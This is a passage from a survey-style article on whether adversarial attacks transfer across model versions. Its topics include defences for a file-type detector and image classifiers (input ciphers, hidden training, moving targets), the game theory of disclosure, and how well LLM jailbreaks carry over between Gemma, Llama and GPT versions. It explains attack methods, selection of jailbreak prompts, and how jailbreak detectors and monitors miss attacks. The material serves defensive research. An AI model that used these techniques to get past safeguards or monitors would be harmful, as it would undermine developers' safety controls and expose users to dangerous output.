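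An attacker can do all this without another leak. Anyone who knows the design and training procedure and can collect similar files can train as many copies as their computing resources allow, and the owner's replacement is another copy of the same kind. A new random start therefore gives the owner no lasting protection, though it does make the attacker use more computing time.

### Changing more than the random start

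Nasr and colleagues then made the private model differ from the public one in other ways. Changing the network's design, such as its depth or the number of bytes each filter covers, weakened attacks further. An attacker who trained copies with many different designs regained some of the lost success, though not reliably against an owner with plenty of computing power.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. The owner can secretly shift these positions by up to a few hundred bytes, so the attacker doesn't know which bytes Magika reads. This worked well against an attacker with one copy. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 copies with randomly chosen positions succeeded more than 90% of the time, and could reduce the work by sending the target a few test files to narrow down the positions.

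In another method, called similarity unpairing, the owner fine-tunes the public model with an extra penalty for having gradients that point the same way as the private model's. This lowers the $\cos\theta$ on which transfer depends. The method hardly affected accuracy, but attackers who trained many copies with the same penalty again recovered much of their success.

Adversarial training had a more obvious drawback. Training the private model to withstand changes of 10 bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to withstand changes of 15 bytes lowered accuracy to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

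The method that held up best uses part of AES, a standard cipher. AES works in rounds, each of which substitutes and mixes bytes in a way that depends on a secret key. Nasr and colleagues pass every 16-byte block of the input through a single round before it reaches the network. The network can still learn from the result, but more rounds scramble the file so thoroughly that accuracy drops sharply. An attacker without the key can't work out what a changed byte will turn into.

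They tested this against an attacker who trained 512 copies with different keys and random starts, then looked for changes that fooled all of them. This attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time, and some of those successes may have been ordinary classification errors. The cipher adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it.

The experiment tested a way to protect a private model from attacks built on a public one, but it also suggests a way to replace leaked models. If a version and its key leak, the owner can train the next version with a new key, which leaves the attacker in much the same position as the one with 512 copies. The cipher doesn't stop attackers who send many queries to the target itself, and even random changes can fool the model if there are enough of them. Nasr and colleagues also suspect that the cipher works on file types because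 their byte patterns are very different, and that a task with subtler patterns could lose much more accuracy.

### Hidden training

The most developed method for image classifiers is optimised hidden training, as Ding and colleagues call it, which was used to produce the eight-version sequence. It trains each version on some extra data unrelated to the task, so that each learns a different irrelevant pattern along with the useful ones.

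The extra data depend on features, the numbers that a network computes from an image just before it assigns a label. One can picture an image's features as a point in space, with images of the same class forming a cluster. The method has four steps:

1. The owner trains an ordinary model and chooses a class to protect, meaning a label that attackers might want their inputs to receive. The owner then takes the features of an image in that class, multiplies them by a number between 1.1 and 1.5, and keeps the new point if it is far enough from the centre of the cluster.
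2. The owner takes 2,000 computer-generated images and alters each one until the ordinary model gives it features close to the chosen point. These images get the protected label, and the owner adds enough of them to equal 20% of that class's real training images.
3. The owner trains a new network from scratch on the real and extra images together. Repeating this with other points produces a pool of 50 candidate models.
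4. After a leak, the owner runs PGD on all the leaked versions at once, tries the resulting images on the remaining candidates, and deploys the candidate that they fool least often.

Suppose a cluster has its centre at (2, 1) and one of its images has features (4, 3), which is 2.8 units away. Multiplying those features by 1.3 gives (5.2, 3.9), which is 4.3 units from the centre. To fit the extra images, the new network has to stretch the protected class's region to that point, which bends the network's decision boundary in a way other versions don't share. Ding and colleagues use only one point per class because several points would pull the boundary in different directions and partly cancel out.

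Ding and colleagues found no useful link between how far apart hidden points lie and how well attacks transfer between the models those points produce. They tried three measures of distance. The method therefore attacks the finished candidates instead of trying to predict which will be safest.

### Two versions with nothing in common

Ding and colleagues proved, for a simple case, that two versions can have no attackable inputs in common. They used the same two-dimensional linear SVMs from which they derived their overlap formulas. The training data form two round clusters, class − on the left and class + on the right. A single hidden point labelled +, placed between the clusters, becomes the + point nearest the − cluster and so determines where the SVM puts its line.

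A hidden point above the horizontal axis tilts the line one way, and its mirror image below the axis tilts it the other way. In the paper's numerical example, the first line misclassifies as + a wedge of class − inputs below the axis, and the second misclassifies a wedge above it. Each wedge has an area of 61.4, and they don't overlap, so no attack that makes the first version output + can do the same to the second, however large the change. This works whenever the lines slope in opposite directions and cross far enough to the right. Two hidden points chosen at random have only a 50% chance of lying on opposite sides of the axis, which is the argument for choosing them carefully.

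A third version can't avoid both wedges. The best option in this construction is a line parallel to the first but moved towards the + cluster, which gives a smaller wedge inside the first one. With a vertical shift of 12 units, the smaller wedge has an area of 21.4, so the compound transferability is 21.4/(61.4 + 61.4), or 0.17. The fourth version is the mirror image of the third. Later pairs have to use smaller shifts, because no hidden point can move the line much further than 12 units, so their wedges are larger.

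| Length of sequence | Smallest shift used | Area of largest later wedge | Bound on compound transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 versions | none | none | 0 |
| 4 versions | 12 | 21.4 | 0.17 |
| 6 versions | 6 | 38.8 | 0.32 |
| 8 versions | 4 | 45.8 | 0.37 |
| 10 versions | 3 | 49.5 | 0.40 |

The areas support these bounds, which appear in the paper's appendix, but a summary table in the main text lists the values for 8 and 10 versions under 6 and 8. The bound can't exceed 0.5 at any sequence length, because even with no shift, a later wedge would cover only one of the two original wedges, or half of their combined area. The owner doesn't need to know the length in advance, because using the shifts in the order 12, 6, 4 and 3 gives the same bounds at each length.

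The bounds cover only attacks that aim for the label +. Moving the line towards the + cluster makes it harder to pass off a − as a +, but easier to do the reverse. From the first version to the third, the area in which class + inputs get the label − grows from about 67 to 130. An owner who cares about only one kind of mistake, such as a banned image passing as harmless, can accept this. For an owner who cares about both kinds, the change mostly replaces one with the other.

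### What hidden training achieves in practice

Ding and colleagues tested the method on real image networks in 2024. The table shows the 50 candidates' average accuracy on unaltered images and how often inputs that fooled one version in an eight-version sequence also fooled another.

| Task | Number of classes | Accuracy without hidden data | Accuracy with hidden data | Mean directional transferability |
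|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces | 1,283 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

Adding the hidden data reduced accuracy only slightly. It even improved accuracy on skin lesions, probably because that training set is small and any additional images make the network less likely to memorise it. Transfer was lowest for faces, although the attacker had by far the largest perturbation budget there. The attacks aim for one protected label, but the model chooses among 1,283 people, so a new version that gets a face wrong could give it many other names.

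An attacker with only one old version therefore needs about five attempts per success on CIFAR-10, and about fifty on faces. But an attacker who had collected every old version succeeded 75% of the time against version 8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.9% when the owner used random hidden data, as Shan and colleagues had done. When the owner protected three classes instead of one, those rates were 86% and 99.4%.

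The drop from 99.9% to 75% hardly matters to someone who floods a website with banned images, since most of them still get through. But for someone who must not fail, the risk of failure on a single attempt rises from less than one in a thousand to one in four, or about one in six for a cautious attacker. By the 20% limit that Shan and colleagues used, hidden training without an input filter protects the owner after one leak but not after two, when the attack success rate was already 26%.

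In the theory's two-dimensional construction, compound transferability for eight versions never exceeds 37%, while the real networks reached twice that. A real network can be wrong in far more directions than a straight line can, and the owner can only choose from 50 candidates instead of placing the boundary exactly. The two figures also measure different things, because the theoretical figure is an average over the whole attackable region, whereas PGD selects the points in it that fool several old versions at once.

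Ding and colleagues protected at most three classes at a time, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label could aim for one of the others. They also assume that the attacker has only the leaked versions. An attacker who knew the method could train more versions with hidden data of their own, much as Magika's attackers trained more copies. To show that such guessing would be hard, Ding and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 candidate as the leaked model and found that attacks on it succeeded less than 20% of the time against 25 of the other 49. However, they had picked a candidate whose attacks transferred poorly on average, and they didn't try combining several guesses.

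At the published speeds, training a pool of 50 candidates on one graphics card takes about 10 hours for CIFAR-10, 31 hours for faces and 46 hours for skin lesions. An owner can do this before any leak and then switch versions immediately if one occurs. The computation required kept Ding and colleagues from testing ImageNet, but their method still needed much less than TRS, which trains all the versions together. For skin lesions and faces, one pass through the training data with TRS took more than 16 hours.

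### Models that keep changing

Hidden training replaces a model after a leak. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argued that models should change constantly, because anyone who finds one mistake in a fixed model can exploit it forever.

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $r$ of ordinary images, and an attacker may submit $m$ images. The attacker sends ordinary images until one is mislabelled, which takes $1/r$ attempts on average, and sends that image again every time after that. The classifier's overall error rate is then about

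$$\frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

With $r$ at 2% and 10,000 submissions, the search takes about 50 attempts and the error rate reaches 99.5%. To keep the error rate to 5%, the classifier would have to mislabel only about one ordinary image in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it usually leaves $r$ unchanged or increases it. Adding randomness to a fixed model helps only up to a point, because the attacker can look for an image that the model gets wrong more than half the time and submit it repeatedly.

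A model that remembers every input and refuses to classify the same one twice defeats this attack and keeps the error rate at 2% or less. Goodfellow offers it only to show that a changing model can do something no fixed model can. It would be impractical as a spam filter because two people may receive the same legitimate message. An attacker could also get around it by adding a little noise to each copy.

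It also fails against an attacker who has the model's parameters. Such an attacker can find 10,000 different mistakes offline and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hoped that better designs would handle a case he called "white fading to black box". In this case, the attacker knows everything about the model at one moment, but the model then changes so unpredictably that this knowledge soon becomes useless. Anyone who steals one version of a model that its owner keeps updating is in this situation.

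Ordinary updates don't seem to change a model enough to rid it of the weaknesses it shares with earlier versions. In Kim and Lee's tests, one-step attacks built on the first stage of an image classifier still worked about 70% of the time after nine updates with one learning method. Defenders can also change a model only so much, because its decision boundary has to stay close to the correct one or it will make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow expected that defenders would have to combine constant change with other measures, such as refusing to classify doubtful inputs, asking people to label suspicious ones, and limiting how many queries each user can send.

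Newer systems keep a pool of models to make the changes larger. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a pool of networks that jointly detect forged sensor readings. The operator periodically renews the pool so that stolen parameters go out of date. *MorphStrata* (2026) creates a pool of forecasting models by randomly altering selected parts of one trained network. Compared with a single fixed model, it reduced error on one strongly periodic dataset by up to 24% under a one-step attack and up to 98% under an iterated one.

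A pool of models made by altering one network may be less varied than it looks. Song and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks transferred better to networks made by altering the old one than to networks trained from scratch. However, altering a network takes much less compute than training a new one, and the compute needed to train many models is the main obstacle to defences of this kind.

### When strong defences share weaknesses

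An owner might use adversarial training to make each new version harder to attack, but a leaked version could then become a better source for attacks on the next one. *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, measured this effect with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how many of the altered photographs the targets still labelled correctly, with each figure averaged over 32 pairs of models.

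| Attack built on | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 33% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained models | 27% | 13% |

Accuracy under attack is highest, at 48%, when an owner replaces a leaked ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. If that model leaks too and the owner replaces it with another adversarially trained model, accuracy drops to 13%, which is lower than when an ordinary model replaces a leaked ordinary model.

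The comparison may understate how well adversarial training works in practice. The models had trained against changes of only 2/255, an eighth of what the attacker was allowed, and they labelled about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. But neither problem explains the gap between 48% and 13%, because both figures come from the same targets.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, repeated the test with a smaller budget of 4/255 and used only images that every model had labelled correctly before the attack. The budget was small because a large change can damage the picture itself, so that many models get it wrong even if they share no particular weakness. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, images that PGD made against one model fooled a different model 6% of the time on average, compared with 30% for direct attacks.

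These classifiers share weaknesses, since a transferred attack kept about a fifth of the strength of a direct one. But its 6% success rate is close to the rate against the first replacement in the hidden-training sequence, and far from the collapse found at 16/255. The danger of a leaked robust model therefore depends heavily on how large a change the attacker can make without being detected.

Switching between ordinary and adversarial training worked better still. Seven attacks built on an ordinary ResNet fooled an adversarially trained ResNet of the same design with at most 2.2% of their images, and attacks in the other direction succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. An owner could use this for only one replacement, because the third version would have to be trained the same way as one of the first two, and an attacker who held both would build the attack on that one.

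The results were much worse for purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. An attack built using one fast purifier fooled systems with eight other purifiers between 58% and 96% of the time, even though these ranged from simple blurring to diffusion models. The average was 80.4%, including the classifier with no purifier. All the systems used one classifier, which the attacker knew, so the test resembles a case where the owner keeps the classifier and replaces only the purifier.

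The shared classifier doesn't fully explain the result. An attack built through a simple blurring filter instead succeeded at most 13% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. The attacker needs to build the attack using a purifier that removes about as much as the target's does. The paper warns that choosing a defence at random for each input, as some systems do, offers little protection if the same altered image gets past all of them.

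### Should the owner reveal that a model is defended?

If attacks work best when the source and target models have had the same kind of training, it helps an attacker to know which kind the target has had. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* uses game theory to work out how much that knowledge helps. It tested nine attacks on public image classifiers, and counted a model as defended if its makers trained or built it to resist adversarial examples.

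In the game, the owner deploys either a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker builds the attack using a model of either kind. The attacker tries to maximize the target's errors, and the owner tries to minimize them. The table gives the error rates on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, an iterated attack, with a budget of 4/255. These rates include the images that targets get wrong without any attack, which make up 24% of images for undefended models and 28% for defended ones.

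| Attack built on | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner reveals the choice, the attacker will always use the matching kind of source. The owner's best choice is then a defended model, with an error rate of 36.41%.

If the choice is secret, the owner can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability of deploying a defended model. The owner wants a $q$ that gives the attacker no reason to prefer one source over the other, so that

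$$58.16(1-q) + 30.01q = 34.84(1-q) + 36.41q.$$

This gives $q = 0.785$. The owner should deploy an undefended model about 22% of the time, and the error rate is then 36.07% whichever source the attacker uses. Revealing the choice therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or three to four extra errors per thousand images.

Disclosure made the owner worse off in 11 of the 18 pairings of nine attacks with two datasets, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. An attacker who could also choose the best of the nine attacks gained 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that openness can harm security, and in this game it does, but only very slightly.

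Announcing whether a model is defended gives an attacker very little help, because the attacker can guess the answer. A sensible owner will usually defend the model, so a sensible attacker builds the attack on a defended source model without being told. Using the wrong kind of source can make the attack much weaker. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of defended models by 17.2 percentage points when the source was also defended, but by only 3.4 points when it was not. An announcement would therefore help an attacker much more if they hadn't expected the model to be defended.

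The result also depends on what the owner reveals. The calculation assumes that an open owner must commit to one kind of model and say which. But in a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the owner could publish the odds of 78% and 22% without being worse off, as long as the outcome of each draw stayed secret. Nasr and colleagues make a similar assumption about Magika's cipher, that the attacker knows everything about the method except the key.

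## Do attacks on language models carry over to later versions?

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and its developers train it to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. When a developer releases a new version, attackers can try the jailbreaks that worked on the old one, as they can with adversarial images. But it is harder to tell whether a jailbreak has worked than whether an adversarial image has, and published success rates depend heavily on how researchers judge success.

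### What counts as success

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the perturbation budget, which limits how much an image attack can change the image. The attacker can reword the request or add any amount of text around it, as long as the model answers the original question.

The model's answers are also partly random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore collect ten responses to each prompt and score each from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest its success. A prompt that gets a full answer three times in ten and a refusal otherwise has a strength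 of 0.3 and a success of 1. Strength matters to someone who can try only once, and success to someone who can keep trying. Both describe a prompt's effect on one model, so neither measures transfer by itself.

Someone also has to read the responses. Researchers usually leave this to another language model, called a judge, which makes mistakes. If a share $a$ of attacks really succeed, and the judge recognises a share $r$ of these but also wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures, the measured success rate is

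$$ra + f(1-a).$$

With $r$ at 95% and $f$ at 10%, a true success rate of 50% is measured as 52.5%, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 14%, nearly three times the true value. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports each judge's false positive rate separately for this reason. Studies of transfer are especially prone to this error because their true success rates are often low.

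*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human reviewers agreed with an automatic judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses it had marked as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on average at telling the harmful responses from the harmless ones. The test was hard because every harmless response in it had already misled one judge, and the same judges would probably do better on ordinary refusals. But attacks that try thousands of variants of a prompt select for these hard cases. A judge that mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful responses will count about ten of every 1,000 failed attempts as successes.

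### Choosing prompts that worked before

Angell and colleagues tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, including successive versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was better when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts, and never poor when the representations were highly similar. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses. The published figures average the two directions for each pair, so we can't tell from them whether old prompts work better on new models or the reverse.

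In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) chose prompts by their earlier successes, as an attacker with several old models might. They generated a pool of jailbreaks using four small open models, ranked the prompts by how many of those models each one broke, and tested the highest-ranked ones on ten other models, some of them newer. The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

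As with images, being selective had a drawback. The top-ranked prompts covered only 77.5% of the 200 harmful requests in the test, while the random selection covered 95%. An attacker who wants one particular answer may find no highly ranked prompt for it. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the best prompts for each request, coverage rose to 100% but the success rate fell to 73.3%.

### Models that differ only by chance

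Unlike the work above, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a model's training data from the effect of chance. It used 150 small models of one billion parameters each. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, to produce a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues used 25 collections of pretraining text, with three base models pretrained separately on each. They made two models from each base model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

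The closest analysis covered twelve models that shared one collection of text. They came from three pretraining runs, with four safety-trained copies of each. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) succeeded at least 90% of the time on all twelve models, and 215 (6.7%) succeeded at most 10% of the time on every model. The other prompts (89%) worked only some of the time, or their success depended on the model.

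To compare pairs of models, Chang and colleagues defined a carry-over rate. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the shares of responses in which models $A$ and $B$ do not refuse a given prompt. The carry-over rate from $A$ to $B$ is

$$\frac{\text{number of prompts with } v_A \geq 0.9 \text{ and } v_B \geq 0.9}{\text{number of prompts with } v_A \geq 0.9}.$$

The table gives this rate for all 150 models. It also gives the correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across prompts, corrected for sampling noise. The last column shows how often the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model also worked on the other.

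| What the two models share | Correlation | Carry-over rate | Effect kept by the strongest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining text, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Changing the pretraining run made much more difference than changing the text. Even repeating a run with the same random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844 between the models, because tiny differences in how the hardware adds numbers grow during training.

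The carry-over rate is a stricter version of directional transferability. Both count only attacks that worked on the first model, but for the carry-over rate an attack must work nine times in ten on each model. Chang and colleagues also average over both directions, which hides any asymmetry between an older model and a newer one. They took their prompts from public collections, so nobody had optimised them against the first model. The first model is therefore a fairer test of a prompt than the source model is in most image experiments.

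The published figures imply that about 22% of prompts met the nine-in-ten standard on a typical model. That share rose to 59% among prompts that had succeeded on an unrelated model, and to 75% among those that had succeeded on a model with the same base model. Most of the gain therefore came from finding prompts that are strong in general.

The strict threshold understates how fully attacks carry over. A prompt that truly works 90% of the time has only a 68% chance of working in at least 18 of 20 trials, so even two identical models would disagree about many such prompts. Complete reversals, in which a prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other, were rare. They occurred in one in about 240,000 comparisons between models with the same base, and in about one in 250 between models with different bases and different text.

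Attackers often reuse a template, a fixed text into which they can insert any harmful request. Out of 91 templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on another model with the same base in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Retrained image classifiers and file-type detectors also varied in how many weaknesses they shared.

The judge overcounted successes, putting the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%. Correcting this against human labels lowered it to 27.8%. The carry-over rates use the judge's uncorrected labels, so some prompts that appear to work reliably may be ones whose refusals the judge repeatedly misclassified. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses themselves, models with the same base still agreed more closely than the others, so the ordering of the carry-over rates is more trustworthy than their exact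 values.

### When the safety training changes

A real update usually involves more than repeating the old safety training in a different order. Chang and colleagues kept the base models but replaced the safety examples with others from public sources. The correlation between the old and new versions of one base model fell to 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs with the same safety training. New safety data thus had a larger effect on which prompts worked than a new pretraining run did.

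The effect depended on the prompts. The correlation stayed at 0.821 on one set of jailbreaks written by people, but fell to 0.390 on prompts from WildJailbreak, whose training examples had been part of the original safety data. A developer who keeps the base model but changes the safety training may therefore remove some old weaknesses and leave others almost untouched. Chang and colleagues give no carry-over rate for this case, so the 75% applies only when the safety training stays the same. They tested the change mainly on three base models, and nobody has repeated the experiment on commercial-scale models.

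### Four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested the four generations of Gemma that Google released between 2024 and 2026. Mitra ran an automated search against each generation three times, with different random seeds, to build varied archives of jailbreaks, then replayed every archive on the other generations. Forward transfer means that prompts found on an older model work on a newer one, and backward transfer means the reverse. An attack counted as successful only if the judge found that the model had not refused and that its answer was harmful.

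| Model | Success of its own archive | Success of other generations' archives | Success of plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | within 1.4–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

Few attacks transferred in either direction. Prompts developed against later models did somewhat better on Gemma 1, the oldest model, than prompts developed against earlier models did on Gemma 4, the newest. Mitra treats this difference as only suggestive because results varied a good deal between seeds.

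The last column makes the transfer rates look even weaker. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, replayed jailbreaks succeeded less often than harmful requests with no jailbreak. The comparison is rough, because each archive had to include many combinations of topic and approach, while the plain requests came straight from a standard list. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the search's improvements carried over to the next generation.

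These rates count every prompt in an archive, including those that had failed on the model they were built for. Gemma 3's archive succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Even if all the successes on Gemma 4 came from prompts that had worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of those prompts would have transferred.

This is far below the 59% to 75% that Chang and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Chang and colleagues started with prompts that worked reliably and counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that looser standard, 44% to 52% of replayed prompts succeeded on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, though most of the answers were harmless. The Gemma generations also differ in size and design, and Mitra's search fitted its prompts to one model, which often weakens transfer between image classifiers too.

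Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than both Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in all three searches, so safety did not rise steadily from one generation to the next. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest overall. Gemma 4 improved unevenly. The attack success rate for cybercrime prompts was 2%, down from 83% on Gemma 3, but for misinformation prompts it was still 53%.

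Three seeds per model are too few to make the difference statistically significant. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the models were equally vulnerable, each split would be equally likely, and 2 of the 20 put the three highest results in one group. The lowest possible $p$-value is therefore 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. Four seeds per model would give 70 splits and lower the minimum to 0.03. The first version of the paper reported $p$-values of about 0.03 from three seeds because of a software error, which Mitra has since corrected.

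More seeds would vary only the search for prompts, so they can't show whether Google would have got an equally vulnerable Gemma 3 by training it again. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that a second training run could differ noticeably. The judge's labels are also uncertain, because in a small check a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers the judge had marked as harmful.

### Earlier evidence on updates

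Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Robustness Over Time* that updates don't always make language models more robust. Their study, which they later extended to newer models, compared versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but the January 2024 version was weaker again. GPT-4o improved during 2024. The first generation of Llama's larger models resisted one attack better than later generations did.

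The jailbreak methods in these tests refine their prompts using the target's replies. The results therefore show how well each version withstood a new attack, but give little evidence of whether old prompts still worked.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models classification tasks with altered wording, prepared on other language models. The November version of GPT-3.5 did worst. On one task its accuracy was only 19% even with unaltered text, compared with 87% and 74% for the other two versions. It often failed to follow the required answer format, so its poor results were partly unrelated to the attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems may have made it better at refusing but worse at other tasks, though they couldn't inspect the model to check.

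### Jailbreaks change too

Attackers also change their prompts as old ones stop working, which makes detectors trained on older jailbreaks less reliable. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

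Retraining the jailbreak detector every week prevented most of the misses, even without new human labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and a new detector learned from those labels as if they were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as many as retraining with true labels did. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

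The method works only if jailbreaks change slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones. It also needs enough initial data. When it started with one week of data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than a detector that was never retrained. It also did badly on two kinds of automated attack absent from its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers.

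For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that ignores how a prompt is worded. If a response looks harmful, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one unfamiliar kind and 79% of the other.

The data only approximate what users sent. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that chose among 76 prompts from a public website according to users' votes. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Attackers who knew about it could change their prompts faster, and might mislead a detector that learns from its own labels.

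### Is there a trade-off between stealth and strength?

Visual stealth has no clear counterpart in attacks on language models. None of these studies measured how suspicious a jailbreak looks to a person, or compared its success with its chance of being noticed at different settings, as researchers do for images by varying how much an attack may change them.

The closest evidence is about how well jailbreaks avoid detection. Piet and colleagues' monitor detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers but only 81.5% of all attempts, and the successful jailbreaks it missed tended to work with fewer kinds of harmful request. Stronger jailbreaks were therefore easier for this monitor to detect, but that follows from its design, since it identifies a jailbreak by testing how widely the jailbreak works.

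The detector that reads only the prompt is a better test of the trade-off between stealth and strength. Of the jailbreaks it missed, 57% produced harmful answers, compared with about 85% of all the jailbreaks, which would also fit a trade-off. However, at a 1% false alarm rate it missed only about 0.2% of jailbreaks, or fewer than ten prompts, so the difference could easily be chance.

Attackers who want to know whether a new version shares the old one's base model may also have to send enough requests to risk detection. Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run 98% of the time from its responses to 50 jailbreak prompts, but this took 1,000 requests because they collected 20 responses to each prompt. After a change of safety data, they could identify the run from 50 prompts only 14% of the time. With nearly all the prompts, they identified it for all twelve models tested,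 but this took more than 64,000 requests per model.
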